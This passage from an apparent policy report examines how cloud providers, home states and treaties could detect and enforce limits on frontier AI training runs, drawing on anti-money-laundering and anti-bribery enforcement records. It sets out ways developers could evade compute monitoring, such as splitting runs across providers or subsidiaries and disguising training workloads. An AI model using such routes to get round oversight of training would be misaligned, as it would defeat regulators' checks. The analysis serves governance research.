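|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary's name and directors | In the contract | In its company register | If the parent discloses them |
| Link between subsidiary and parent | If the ownership checks work | If its register covers foreign owners | If the parent discloses it |
| Number of chips and length of rental | In the contract | If it requires operators to report | If the parent discloses them |
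| Running total of chip-hours | In its billing records | If it requires operators to report | If the parent discloses it |
| Whether the chips are training a model | Can estimate | Can inspect the site | If the parent discloses it |
| Earlier training of the same model elsewhere | If the customer declares it | If the customer declares it | Can order the parent to disclose it |

The home state has the most power over the parent, but depends on it for nearly all its information. Heim and colleagues suggest a way around this, although their aim was to avoid privacy disputes between the United States and its allies. They write that the United States could let providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is domiciled, and the two governments would then exchange some of the information.

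Under this wording, the report in the example would go to the host state, because the customer is the subsidiary, which is domiciled there. A treaty should instead require the report to go to the state of the customer's ultimate parent, with a copy to the host state. The home regulator could then compare the chip-hours reported by the provider with the weekly totals that the parent must submit under the model clause, so the parent would need the provider's help to lie.

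### What American rules have asked of providers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule similar to Egan and Heim's scheme. Rapa and Evans (2024), in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, explain that it would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to identify foreign account holders and their beneficial owners. According to The National Law Review, the information would have included names, addresses, sources of payment and the internet addresses from which customers used the service. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it.

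Providers would also have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. An American developer's Malaysian subsidiary would have counted as a foreign customer, but not the developer itself if it rented in its own name. The provider in the common example isn't American, so the rule would have covered it only if it was reselling an American company's service.

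Another weakness of the proposal was that its identity checks applied to every foreign customer, however small. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites criticism that this would do little to stop hackers but would harm privacy and make American providers less competitive.

The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty. The identity checks came from a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, and he left it in place.

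In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a list of warning signs for companies that sell advanced chips. One was a customer that had never bought such chips before October 2022, when the main controls on China began. Another was a data centre that couldn't confirm it had enough power, cooling and space for the machines. The Bureau also advised sellers to find out where a customer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. This guidance didn't require sellers to keep records on customers or report them, but a company that ignores a warning sign may struggle to argue that it didn't know what its customer was doing.

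The November 2026 rule made some of this advice mandatory. BIS now requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other listed countries. This is broader than the licence test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If a Chinese investor owned 30 per cent of a company run from Singapore, the data centre might not need a licence to serve the company but would still have to find out about the investor.

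Operators also have to know how much computing power each Chinese customer gets, because the licence requirement starts at a certain volume. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate. But the checks concern a customer's nationality, so a developer with no links to the listed countries passes them whatever the size of its model.

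In July 2026 Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia builds a white list*. In early November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling its data-centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to companies that aren't Chinese, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the 51 per cent as a share of revenue.

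A chip supplier can evidently impose customer rules on providers in many countries faster than a legislature could. But a limit based on share of revenue is a poor way to restrict training, because a bigger provider can rent more chips to the same developer without exceeding it. A provider with about 102,000 H100s, all rented at the same price, could rent the example's 50,000 to one Chinese company and still meet Nvidia's condition. The November rule, which came out about two weeks after the report, would require an American licence for that rental.

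### Duties in Europe and Asia

The European Union requires the developer, rather than the cloud provider, to report large training runs. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Heim and colleagues note that EU energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power use and data traffic. The example's 64-megawatt cluster would be far above that threshold, but these reports don't cover a data centre's customers.

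Another EU law could hinder reports to a foreign home state. The Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the Union if this would conflict with European or national law. A provider with a site in Finland might therefore hesitate to report a customer's chip-hours to the US or Chinese government unless a treaty clearly allowed it.

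China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud already requires cloud and server-hosting providers to obtain customers' real identities before serving them. The law applies only to services in China. Because it is meant to catch fraudsters, it doesn't require providers to report how much computing power a customer uses. A Chinese regulator that wanted to know about training in Malaysia would have to ask the parent company.

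Singapore and Malaysia have focused on who owns companies. Singaporean companies have had to keep a register of the people who control them since 2017, and Malaysian companies have had to report their beneficial owners to the state since 2024. Malaysia also requires cloud providers to register for a licence, though the conditions are light. A provider in either country can use the ownership rules to find out more about a customer, but none of these rules requires the provider to tell the government about a training run. The monitoring law that Malaysia's trade minister described in November 2026 could add that requirement.

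### How far a provider's nationality extends a state's reach

A state may have power over a provider even if the computers and the developer are both elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens outside the United States. They used an AI search tool to look for data-centre projects in 193 countries and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a total investment of $360 billion, and looked up which company operated each one.

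| Nationality of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Same as the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies' share was higher still among projects with a reported AI purpose, at 27 per cent of projects and 56 per cent of investment. Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that the United States itself hosts 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity. If American companies ran 48 per cent of the rest, the US government could regulate about three-quarters of the total, because the computers were either on American soil or operated by an American company.

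That is only a rough guide, since it treats money announced for data centres as if it were installed computing power. The researchers used investment because most projects don't publish the number of chips, and they warn that costs vary between countries. They also counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. Their list of well-known operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers who have their own machines. Such a company can cut off the power but may not know what its tenants' customers are computing.

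If the American and Chinese governments ran a scheme to limit training, it would miss the 11 per cent of investment in projects that host-country companies operate. If half of the unidentified investment belongs to companies outside the United States and China, the scheme would miss 29 per cent of the total, even if no one tried to evade it. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so they leave out much of Malaysia's later boom and the largest campus in the Emirates.

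In the known cases of offshore training, Chinese developers mostly rented from South-East Asian companies such as Megaspeed and Aolani, over which the United States has no jurisdiction based on nationality. If the United States placed strict duties on American providers alone, more customers would probably go to companies like these. It can still threaten to cut off these companies' supply of chips, but the scheme would then depend on export controls again.

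Nationality can be complicated for providers too, because the company that owns the machines is often a local subsidiary, like Megaspeed's Speedmatrix, and so a national of the host state. If the provider's home state ordered the parent to close an account and the host state told the subsidiary to keep it open, the provider would have to disobey one of them.

### How well companies check identities

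Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on the rules against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, promotes those rules through 40 recommendations and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply proper safeguards. Both papers suggest a similar body for computing. How well companies follow the existing rules is therefore relevant.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company without attracting attention, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Under the international standard, the firms should have asked for documents proving who would own the new company, such as a certified copy of a passport.

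The researchers varied the emails at random. Some came from an apparently harmless customer in a country with little corruption, such as Norway. Others came from someone who worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or whose background suggested a link to terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and others offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

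In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them noticeably more careful, and offering them more money made them less careful.

The experiment doesn't show that cloud providers would be equally careless. The researchers looked at the firms' emails, and a firm that asked for nothing at first might have asked later, before it created the company. These firms also sell a cheap product to thousands of customers, while a cloud provider negotiating a $280 million contract has months to study the customer and good reason to make sure it can pay.

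But a provider often relies on documents that someone else has checked badly. A provider dealing with the Malaysian company in Huang and Lin's account could confirm that the company and its offshore parent existed without discovering the Chinese developer behind them. To find the developer, the provider would have to ask who was paying and whose engineers would use the machines.

Some countries have tightened their rules since the experiment. Singapore, for example, now requires firms that form companies for clients to register and carry out anti-money-laundering checks. The United States has loosened its rules. Egan and Heim had hoped that a national register of beneficial owners, due to begin in 2024, would make shell companies easier to detect. In August 2026 the Treasury ended the reporting duty for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*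 (2026). American export rules now require a foreign data centre to investigate who owns its customers, but it can't rely on an American register to find out who owns a Delaware company.

Penalties seem to work better than reminders. Egan and Heim recall that from 1972 until 1985, American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions, and regulators did not enforce it. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports rose sharply across the industry. Customers also began to split up their payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

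### Dividing and disguising a run

The subsidiary in the example could also split its run between two providers, as it could between two host countries, so that neither billed it for enough hours to exceed the limit. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it does in total. Very few customers need 50,000 connected chips, so the first provider could report the subsidiary as a possible frontier developer long before it moved to the second.

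Providers could also compare their customer lists. Competition law may restrict this in the United States, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a new statute. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the others. This would miss a developer that used a different subsidiary with each provider, unless the providers compared ultimate parents, which they would have to identify through the identity checks.

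Even with a single provider, it can be difficult to tell training from other uses. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and learned that many already collected data on how busy the chips were and how the machines communicated. In one test on more than 3,000 jobs, software used such data to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary more, and that a 5 per cent error rate might already be too high. At that rate, a provider that checked 1,000 jobs would misclassify about 50, and could report an innocent customer or shut down a legitimate service as a result.

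Since 2024, developers have also begun putting much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing these answers uses the chips in much the same way as answering users' questions, so a provider that looked only for the steady pattern of older training runs could miss a large part of the training computation. Counting all the chip-hours a customer uses avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

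Providers could learn more by reading the customer's code, but their contracts usually forbid it. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip to prevent the provider from seeing the customer's code and data. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove how much computation it had used without revealing anything else. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes early research on this, but nobody had fully tested it in commercial use when the paper came out.

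Customers may also worry about what governments would do with the reports. A regulator that knows how many chip-hours a rival country is using can estimate how large that country's next models might be. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services on request, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to get access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. A treaty could limit the reports to a customer's name and total computation, but its members would still have to trust each other not to use this information for espionage.

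### Providers that depend on the developer

The scheme works best when the provider is independent of the developer and can afford to lose it as a customer. But many leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to a provider. Google trains its models on its own computers, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in developers that rent from them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, so that it couldn't avoid them by claiming to have no customers. The company would then be checking itself, though, and the regulator would again have to trust what the developer reports.

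Proposals for these cases include closer outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. Competition authorities could also restrict the closest partnerships. A state could make a provider's licence depend on honest reporting, and the threat of losing it would be serious for a company with billions of dollars' worth of machines in that state.

Small providers can be just as dependent, as Megaspeed seems to have been on Apex's advance payment. A provider in this position knows its customer very well, but could lose most of its business by reporting it. Megaspeed already knew most of what an identity check would have revealed about Apex. Singapore might have learned a good deal from a duty to report the order, but the Singaporean rules described above did not include one.

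## The sceptical view, tested on the record of anti-bribery law

Suppose the home state has joined the treaty and passed something like the model clause, and the parent company's accurate weekly reports show the regulator that the run is about to cross the limit. The government can still let the run finish, and sceptics expect that it will.

### Why a home state might look away

The sceptics draw on realism, the view in international relations that states compete for power and security because no higher authority protects them. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that a state may refuse a deal that would benefit it if a rival would benefit more. John Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), argued that states fear cheating most in military matters, because a new weapon can change the balance of power before the other side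 can respond.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar case about AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks that once the American and Chinese governments take the dangers of advanced AI seriously, they will also see how much military and economic power depends on it. Each would then have a strong reason to break a treaty and would expect the other to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race between AI teams that can go faster by taking less care. In the model, teams take more risks the more they mind losing to each other. They can also take more risks when they know how far their rivals have got, which suggests that openness about training doesn't always make a race safer.

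In an example with invented numbers, letting a forbidden run finish is worth $50 billion to the home state but carries a one in 1,000 risk of an accident that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the world would be better off without the run. But if a fifth of the damage would fall on the home state, its expected loss is $20 billion, and it gains $30 billion on balance by doing nothing. Other treaty members could deter it only by making it expect to lose more than $30 billion. If they had an even chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $60 billion.

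The home state has even less reason to act if it thinks a rival will train a similar model anyway, because stopping its own firm would then remove less of the risk. It also has an excuse when the training happens abroad, because it has no right to inspect the site and can say that it didn't know.

Other theorists are more hopeful. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can keep agreements if they deal with each other repeatedly and institutions help them see who is complying. Duncan Snidal (1991) showed that worries about relative gains matter less as more states take part, because any one rival's gain is then less threatening. Frontier AI is a hard case by his standard, since two states dominate it.

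No government has had to enforce an international training limit against one of its own firms, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. Foreign bribery is a good comparison because the incentives are similar. A company that bribes a foreign minister to win a contract brings profits and jobs home, while most of the harm falls on the minister's country. The home government can say it knew nothing about the payment. It may also fear that if it stops its own companies from paying bribes, a foreign competitor will pay and win the contract.

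### From an American law to a treaty

In the mid-1970s, investigations after the Watergate scandal revealed that American companies had paid off foreign officials. More than 400 companies admitted to questionable payments totalling over $300 million. Senator William Proxmire introduced the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which passed easily in both houses, and President Carter signed it in December 1977. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), the chairman of Gulf Oil, one of the companies involved in the payments scandal, supported the bill. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed it as unnecessary and unenforceable.

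The Act makes it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win or keep business. It also requires companies whose securities trade in the United States to keep accurate books, since a company can rarely pay large bribes without disguising them in its accounts. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings civil cases against companies listed in the United States.

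American companies soon complained that the law handicapped them. In a survey that Congress's auditors published in 1981, more than 30 per cent of respondents doing business abroad said they had lost business because of it. Companies had an interest in saying so, but *Forbidden Payment* (1995), by the economist James Hines, gives the complaint some support. It found that after 1977 American business activity in countries where bribery was common fell relative to activity in other countries.

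Other governments were slow to give up their companies' advantage. Before 1997, companies in many exporting countries could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income, according to Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25*. The US government prosecuted few cases in the Act's first two decades. Congress kept the law, but in 1988 it asked the president to seek an agreement that would also bind America's competitors.

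The negotiations took place in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They produced the Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which took effect in 1999 and now has 46 parties. Four of its articles are especially relevant to a training treaty:

- Article 1 requires each party to make it a crime for anyone to bribe a foreign official to gain an advantage in international business.
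- Article 2 requires each party to make companies liable as well as individuals, in a way that fits its legal system.
- Article 4 requires each party to cover bribery that takes place at least partly on its territory. A party that can already prosecute its nationals for crimes abroad must do the same for bribery.
- Article 5 forbids prosecutors to let "considerations of national economic interest", relations with another state or the identity of the suspect influence a case.

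The nationality duty in Article 4 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention is weaker than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it depends on what a country's law already allows. A training treaty that copied it could leave a home state free to do nothing about training runs abroad. Article 5 deals directly with the sceptics' objection by forbidding a government to protect a company because of its value to that government.

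The parties review each other's compliance. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* explains that the group, made up of member governments, meets four times a year in Paris to discuss and adopt reports on individual countries. A country can't veto the findings about itself, and the OECD publishes every report. The OECD's *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery* describes the steps that follow if a country responds poorly, from a visit by technical experts to a public warning that businesses should take extra care with that country's companies. The group cannot fine a government or prosecute anyone.

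### How far the bribery laws reach

Until 1998, American prosecutors had to show that a briber had used the US mail or some other channel of American commerce, such as a bank transfer. To meet the convention's requirements, Congress removed this condition for US nationals and for companies organised under American law. An American executive who hands over cash in Jakarta now commits a crime even if no part of the deal involves the United States. Congress also extended the law to any foreigner who helps arrange a bribe while on American territory.

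The 1998 amendment doesn't treat a foreign subsidiary as American just because an American company owns it. Prosecutors can charge the parent, but they have to prove that it authorised the bribe or that the subsidiary was acting as its agent. In an AI training case, the home state might similarly have to prove that executives at headquarters had approved the size of the run.

Section 7 of Britain's Bribery Act 2010 avoids this problem. A company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it, such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary, pays a bribe to win it business. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone senior knew. The company's only defence is to prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The offence covers companies incorporated in the United Kingdom and foreign companies that do part of their business there. Lordi (2012) thought this reach could cause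 problems.

A settlement with the defence company Ultra Electronics shows how section 7 works. In May 2026 Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached a deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra, which suspends a charge as long as the company meets certain conditions. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) explains that a joint venture Ultra formed in Oman hired a "fixer" to influence an airport contract. People associated with Ultra also allegedly tried to bribe officials in Algeria. Ultra agreed to pay £10 million in fines and £4.8 million in costs, although it made no profit on the contracts.

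An offence of failing to prevent a training run above the limit would suit the common example. The home state would only have to prove that the run exceeded the limit and that the subsidiary or a contractor carried it out for the parent. The parent would then have to show that it had taken proper precautions, for example by telling its engineers to stop at a set total and checking that they did. The offence would be less strict on a joint-venture partner than the model clause's duty to "ensure" compliance, and much harder to evade than a law requiring proof of an order from headquarters.

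Individual foreigners are harder to reach, as the American case against Lawrence Hoskins showed. Hoskins was a British executive who worked in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom. Prosecutors accused him of working with Alstom's Connecticut subsidiary to help arrange bribes to Indonesian officials for a $118 million power-plant contract. He never entered the United States while he worked on the deal.

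The federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2018 that prosecutors couldn't use a conspiracy charge to reach a foreigner outside the groups the Act lists, such as employees and agents of American companies or people who act on American soil. A jury then convicted Hoskins as an agent of the Connecticut subsidiary, but the trial judge overturned the bribery convictions. The appeals court agreed in 2022 because the subsidiary had not controlled his work, but it let his money-laundering convictions stand.

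If a training law used the FCPA's list, a Malaysian engineer working for the subsidiary in Johor would usually be outside the home state's jurisdiction. This gap probably matters less for training than for bribery, because the parent can stop the training run without the engineer's help.

### How much governments enforce

By the end of 2024, the parties to the convention had convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings. They had imposed another 201 sanctions in civil and administrative proceedings, according to OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). So some states do enforce such laws. But 315 companies in 26 years is only about 12 a year, across countries that account for more than two-thirds of world exports.

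Sixteen of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind. Criminal sanctions against individuals also fell, from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024. The figures overstate home states' willingness to punish their own companies and citizens, because they include cases against foreigners. When the United States fines a French company, the total rises even if France has done nothing.

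Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group, rates countries on their enforcement record. It gives points for opening investigations, filing charges and concluding cases, with the most for major cases that end in substantial penalties, according to Global Trade Review's *Enforcement against cross-border bribery declines further, report finds*. It then compares each country's score with its share of world exports, since a large exporter has more companies to watch. The 2022 edition used data from 2018 to 2021 on 47 exporters, including four outside the convention: China, India, Hong Kong and Singapore.

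| Rating | Exporters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 | United States, Switzerland |
| Moderate | 7 | Britain, France, Germany |
| Limited | 18 | Canada, Italy, the Netherlands |
| Little or none | 20 | China, India, Japan |

According to Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022*, the two countries that actively enforced the rules had 11.8 per cent of world exports, while the 38 in the two lowest enforcement groups had 55 per cent. Active enforcers' share had stayed above 20 per cent from 2009 until it began to fall in 2020. The pandemic slowed investigations, but enforcement had been declining since 2018. The full lists appear in HSE University's *A Report on the Implementation of the OECD Antibribery Convention Released*.

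These ratings are based on the number of cases, so a country whose companies rarely paid bribes would score badly, but that is unlikely to explain 38 low ratings. Belgium, one of the countries in the lowest group, convicted five people and sanctioned no companies between 2013 and its next OECD review, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*. It had improved its laws in the meantime, which suggests that governments find it much easier to pass a law than to use it against their own exporters.

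### What made governments act

Britain's treatment of BAE Systems, its largest arms company, is the sceptics' best example. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE's sales to Saudi Arabia after Saudi officials threatened to stop cooperating with Britain against terrorism. Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids prosecutors from considering relations with another state, but the government said it was protecting British lives. In 2008 Britain's highest court ruled the decision lawful.

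The US Justice Department opened its own investigation into BAE, and in 2010 the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to make false statements to the American government and paid a $400 million fine. The OECD's reviewers had criticised Britain for years over its outdated bribery laws. Parliament passed the Bribery Act two months after BAE agreed to plead guilty. Pressure from abroad probably helped, although British reformers had wanted a new law since the 1990s.

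Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether such pressure works more generally. They tracked when American prosecutors took action that reached into a country and when that country enforced its own foreign-bribery law. Countries that had experienced an American case were twenty times more likely to enforce their own laws.

American prosecutors didn't choose their cases at random, however. They may have pursued companies from countries whose officials had already begun to investigate or were willing to share evidence, and some of those countries would have acted anyway. Enforcement was also so rare at first that even a twentyfold increase could leave it uncommon.

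France is a plausible example of the effect. In 2014 Alstom pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $772 million, and French politicians complained that the money was going to the American treasury. Two years later France created an anti-corruption agency and a way to settle corporate cases without a trial, perhaps so that it could collect fines that would otherwise go to other governments. When Airbus settled bribery charges in 2020 for about €3.6 billion, more than half went to France, and the rest to Britain and the United States.

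Brewster (2020) argues that the convention also made the United States more willing to enforce its own law. American prosecutors could now investigate both domestic companies and their foreign rivals, which weakened the complaint that the FCPA put Americans at a disadvantage. When she wrote, foreign companies had paid seven of the ten largest FCPA penalties. Arnold & Porter's *The Extraterritorial Reach of the FCPA* (2012) reports that in 2011, foreign companies were 41 per cent of those investigated but paid 72 per cent of the penalties.

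These figures fit Brewster's explanation at least as well as the realist one. A realist could argue that the United States enforced most enthusiastically when it could fine foreign competitors, so its record is weaker evidence of how it would treat a leading American company. But most of the companies under investigation were American, and the foreign ones may have been fined more because they had paid larger bribes.

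It is harder to measure whether the reviews change companies' behaviour, because managers rarely admit to bribery. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky dealt with this problem in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018), using surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Managers received a list of things companies do to speed up official paperwork and were asked how many they had done, but not which ones. For a randomly chosen group, the list also included paying a bribe, so managers could count a bribe in their total without revealing it. If that group reported an average of 2.2 activities and the others 2.0, about 20 per cent of the companies had paid a bribe.

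Jensen and Malesky compared companies from countries in the convention with companies from other countries, before and after the OECD began a round of reviews in 2010 that focused on enforcement. Bribery fell among companies from convention countries relative to the rest. This is better evidence than a count of prosecutions because it measures what companies did. But the study covers only one host country, and other events could have contributed to the difference, such as the record fines against the German company Siemens in 2008 and Britain's new law.

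The same surveys also support one of the sceptics' fears. In a later study, Chapman, Jensen, Malesky and Wolford found signs that companies from countries outside the convention bribed more when their competitors held back. If only some home states kept a training limit, developers in the other states would have a similar opportunity, in addition to any business they gained from firms that moved there.

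### The American pause of 2025

For most of this period, the United States put pressure on other countries. But on 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the FCPA. The White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) describes the Act as "stretched beyond proper bounds" in a way that harms American interests. According to Drew, Segall and Sawyer (2026), the order required the attorney general to stop opening new investigations for 180 days, review existing cases and write new guidelines.

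The administration's reasons were close to what realists would predict. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) argues that national security depends on American companies "gaining strategic commercial advantages around the world". Trump said the law "sounds good on paper" but was a disaster in practice, according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*. The president could suspend most of the law's effect with his signature, even though Congress had not repealed the Act and the United States had not left the convention.

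The pause lasted about four months, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update*. On 9 June 2025 the Justice Department issued guidelines telling prosecutors to give priority to four kinds of cases:

- bribery linked to drug cartels and other international criminal groups;
- bribery that deprives identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete;
- bribery that threatens national security, for instance in defence or critical infrastructure;
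- serious misconduct, as opposed to routine business courtesies.

The guidelines say that prosecutors should not choose cases by nationality, but the second priority points them towards foreign companies that have won contracts over American competitors. A senior official must also approve each new case, which gives political appointees more control over which companies the department pursues.

Enforcement resumed at a much lower level. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review* counted seven Justice Department actions in 2025, two of them against companies, and none by the SEC, the lowest total since 2010. Gibson Dunn reported that the SEC had apparently disbanded its specialist unit. The SEC had still brought no new case by mid-July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The Justice Department's unit had roughly a dozen prosecutors in January, according to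 Safwat's *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA* (2026). Three more prosecutors announced in June that they were leaving, though the department then advertised for replacements.

The department still pursued an American company in July 2026, when it reached an agreement with Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company whose customs brokers had bribed Mexican officials to avoid border inspections. A&O Shearman's *DOJ And Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026) puts the penalty at just under $9.8 million, plus about $414,000 in forfeited gains. The case suited an administration concerned with the Mexican border, so it doesn't show that the department would be as willing to punish a company for winning a strategic contract through bribery.

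In May 2026 the department also asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, whom it had accused in 2024 of taking part in a scheme to pay Indian officials about $265 million in bribes. It told the judge that India was better placed to handle the matter. Miller & Chevalier report that Adani's lawyers had mentioned a possible $10 billion investment in the United States, although the department denied that this affected its decision. If American prosecutors leave more foreign cases to the companies' home states, those states will no longer face one of the pressures that Kaczmarek and Newman identified.

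Even so, the United States still criticises other governments for weak enforcement. In July 2026 it announced a 25 per cent tariff on imports from Brazil, partly, it said, because Brazil had done too little to combat bribery. A powerful state can evidently demand more of others than of itself, and a treaty on AI training would face the same problem if the United States were its main enforcer.

The OECD's reviews don't seem to have reversed the decline in American enforcement. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration’s Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) expressed hope that having to explain the policy to other members in December 2025 might restrain the administration. Nephew's *A Year Later* (2026) concluded in March 2026 that the pause, staff cuts and reversals of sanctions had weakened both enforcement and American leadership. The reviews may have prevented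 something worse, but the number of cases can't show whether they did.

### Europe without American leadership

European governments have tried to fill some of the gap. In March 2025, prosecutors in Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint task force on international bribery. In *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, Kozlov (2026) sees recent developments as a sign that Europe is committed to anti-corruption rules even without the United States.

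In April 2026 the European Union adopted a directive that requires all its members to use common definitions of corruption offences and sets minimum levels for the maximum penalties. For companies, these minimums range from 3 to 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, or from €24 million to €40 million. Members have until mid-2028 to change their laws. A German bill introduced the same month would raise the maximum fine for a company whose manager deliberately commits an offence from €10 million to €40 million.

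It's too early to say how much this will achieve. The EU had been working on the directive since 2023, and Ultra's contracts in Algeria dated from 2016 and 2017, so neither the directive nor the British settlement began as a response to Trump. But European governments went ahead after the United States had given them an excuse to stop. A simple version of realism would predict that they'd relax enforcement once their main competitor did.

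Cooperation with Washington has continued too. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2026* (2026) reports that the French medical-device company Balt settled bribery allegations with American and French prosecutors together that month. An OECD study counted 31 coordinated settlements between December 2008 and March 2026, according to anticor.world's *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases* (2026). The practice began with the Siemens case, which American and German prosecutors settled on the same day.

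### From bribes to training runs

A large training run should be much easier for a home state to find than a bribe, which any of thousands of exporters can disguise as a consultant's fee. A government that missed a 117-day run on 50,000 chips would struggle to claim that it had looked hard. Reporters have already covered Chinese developers' use of data centres in South-East Asia, so some runs would probably become public even if the home state kept quiet.

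Speed is a much bigger problem. Bribery law works mainly by punishing companies after the offence, often years later. Ultra settled about nine years after the Algerian contracts. In October 2026 a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet pleaded guilty in a case the company had settled in 2012, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). He had been a fugitive until that May. The example run crosses the limit on day 59, and a fine cannot undo the training once the developer has the model.

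Criminal trials can also fail because of problems with evidence from abroad. The first person the Justice Department charged under the FCPA after the pause was Ramón Rovirosa, a businessman accused of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company. A jury convicted him in December 2025, but the judge overturned the verdict because prosecutors had relied on translated messages without calling the translators as witnesses. The department has appealed. A training regulator should therefore have the power to halt a run on reasonable suspicion and leave questions of guilt for later. Halting a lawful run would be expensive, but the developer could resume from its last saved copy.

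A treaty on training would also need higher compliance than anti-bribery law, which can do some good if it prevents half of all bribes. If one oversized run could produce a model that causes irreversible harm, stopping most such runs may not be enough. Suppose home states have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each forbidden run, and developers attempt five. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. No country's bribery record comes close to suggesting that it would stop 80 per cent of forbidden runs.

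A government would also have a much stronger motive to protect a company if it expected a military advantage from the company's model. Britain protected BAE, and the United States paused its anti-bribery law to help ordinary exporters, even though few foreign contracts affect the balance of power. A government protecting an AI company would probably invoke national security, as Britain did, so a clause modelled on Article 5 should rule out that excuse as well as economic interest. The clause would make a violation harder to deny, though it wouldn't stop a determined government.

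However, a home state has a stake in AI safety that it lacks in preventing foreign bribery. A bribe in Jakarta does little damage in Washington or Beijing, but a dangerous model could harm the country whose company trained it as much as any other. In the invented example, the home state allowed the run because only a fifth of the damage would fall on it. If the accident threatened its survival, it might value its share of the expected loss at more than the $50 billion gain, and would then have reason to stop the run even without a treaty. This incentive depends on whether its leaders believe in the danger, so it gives the least protection against risks they consider remote.

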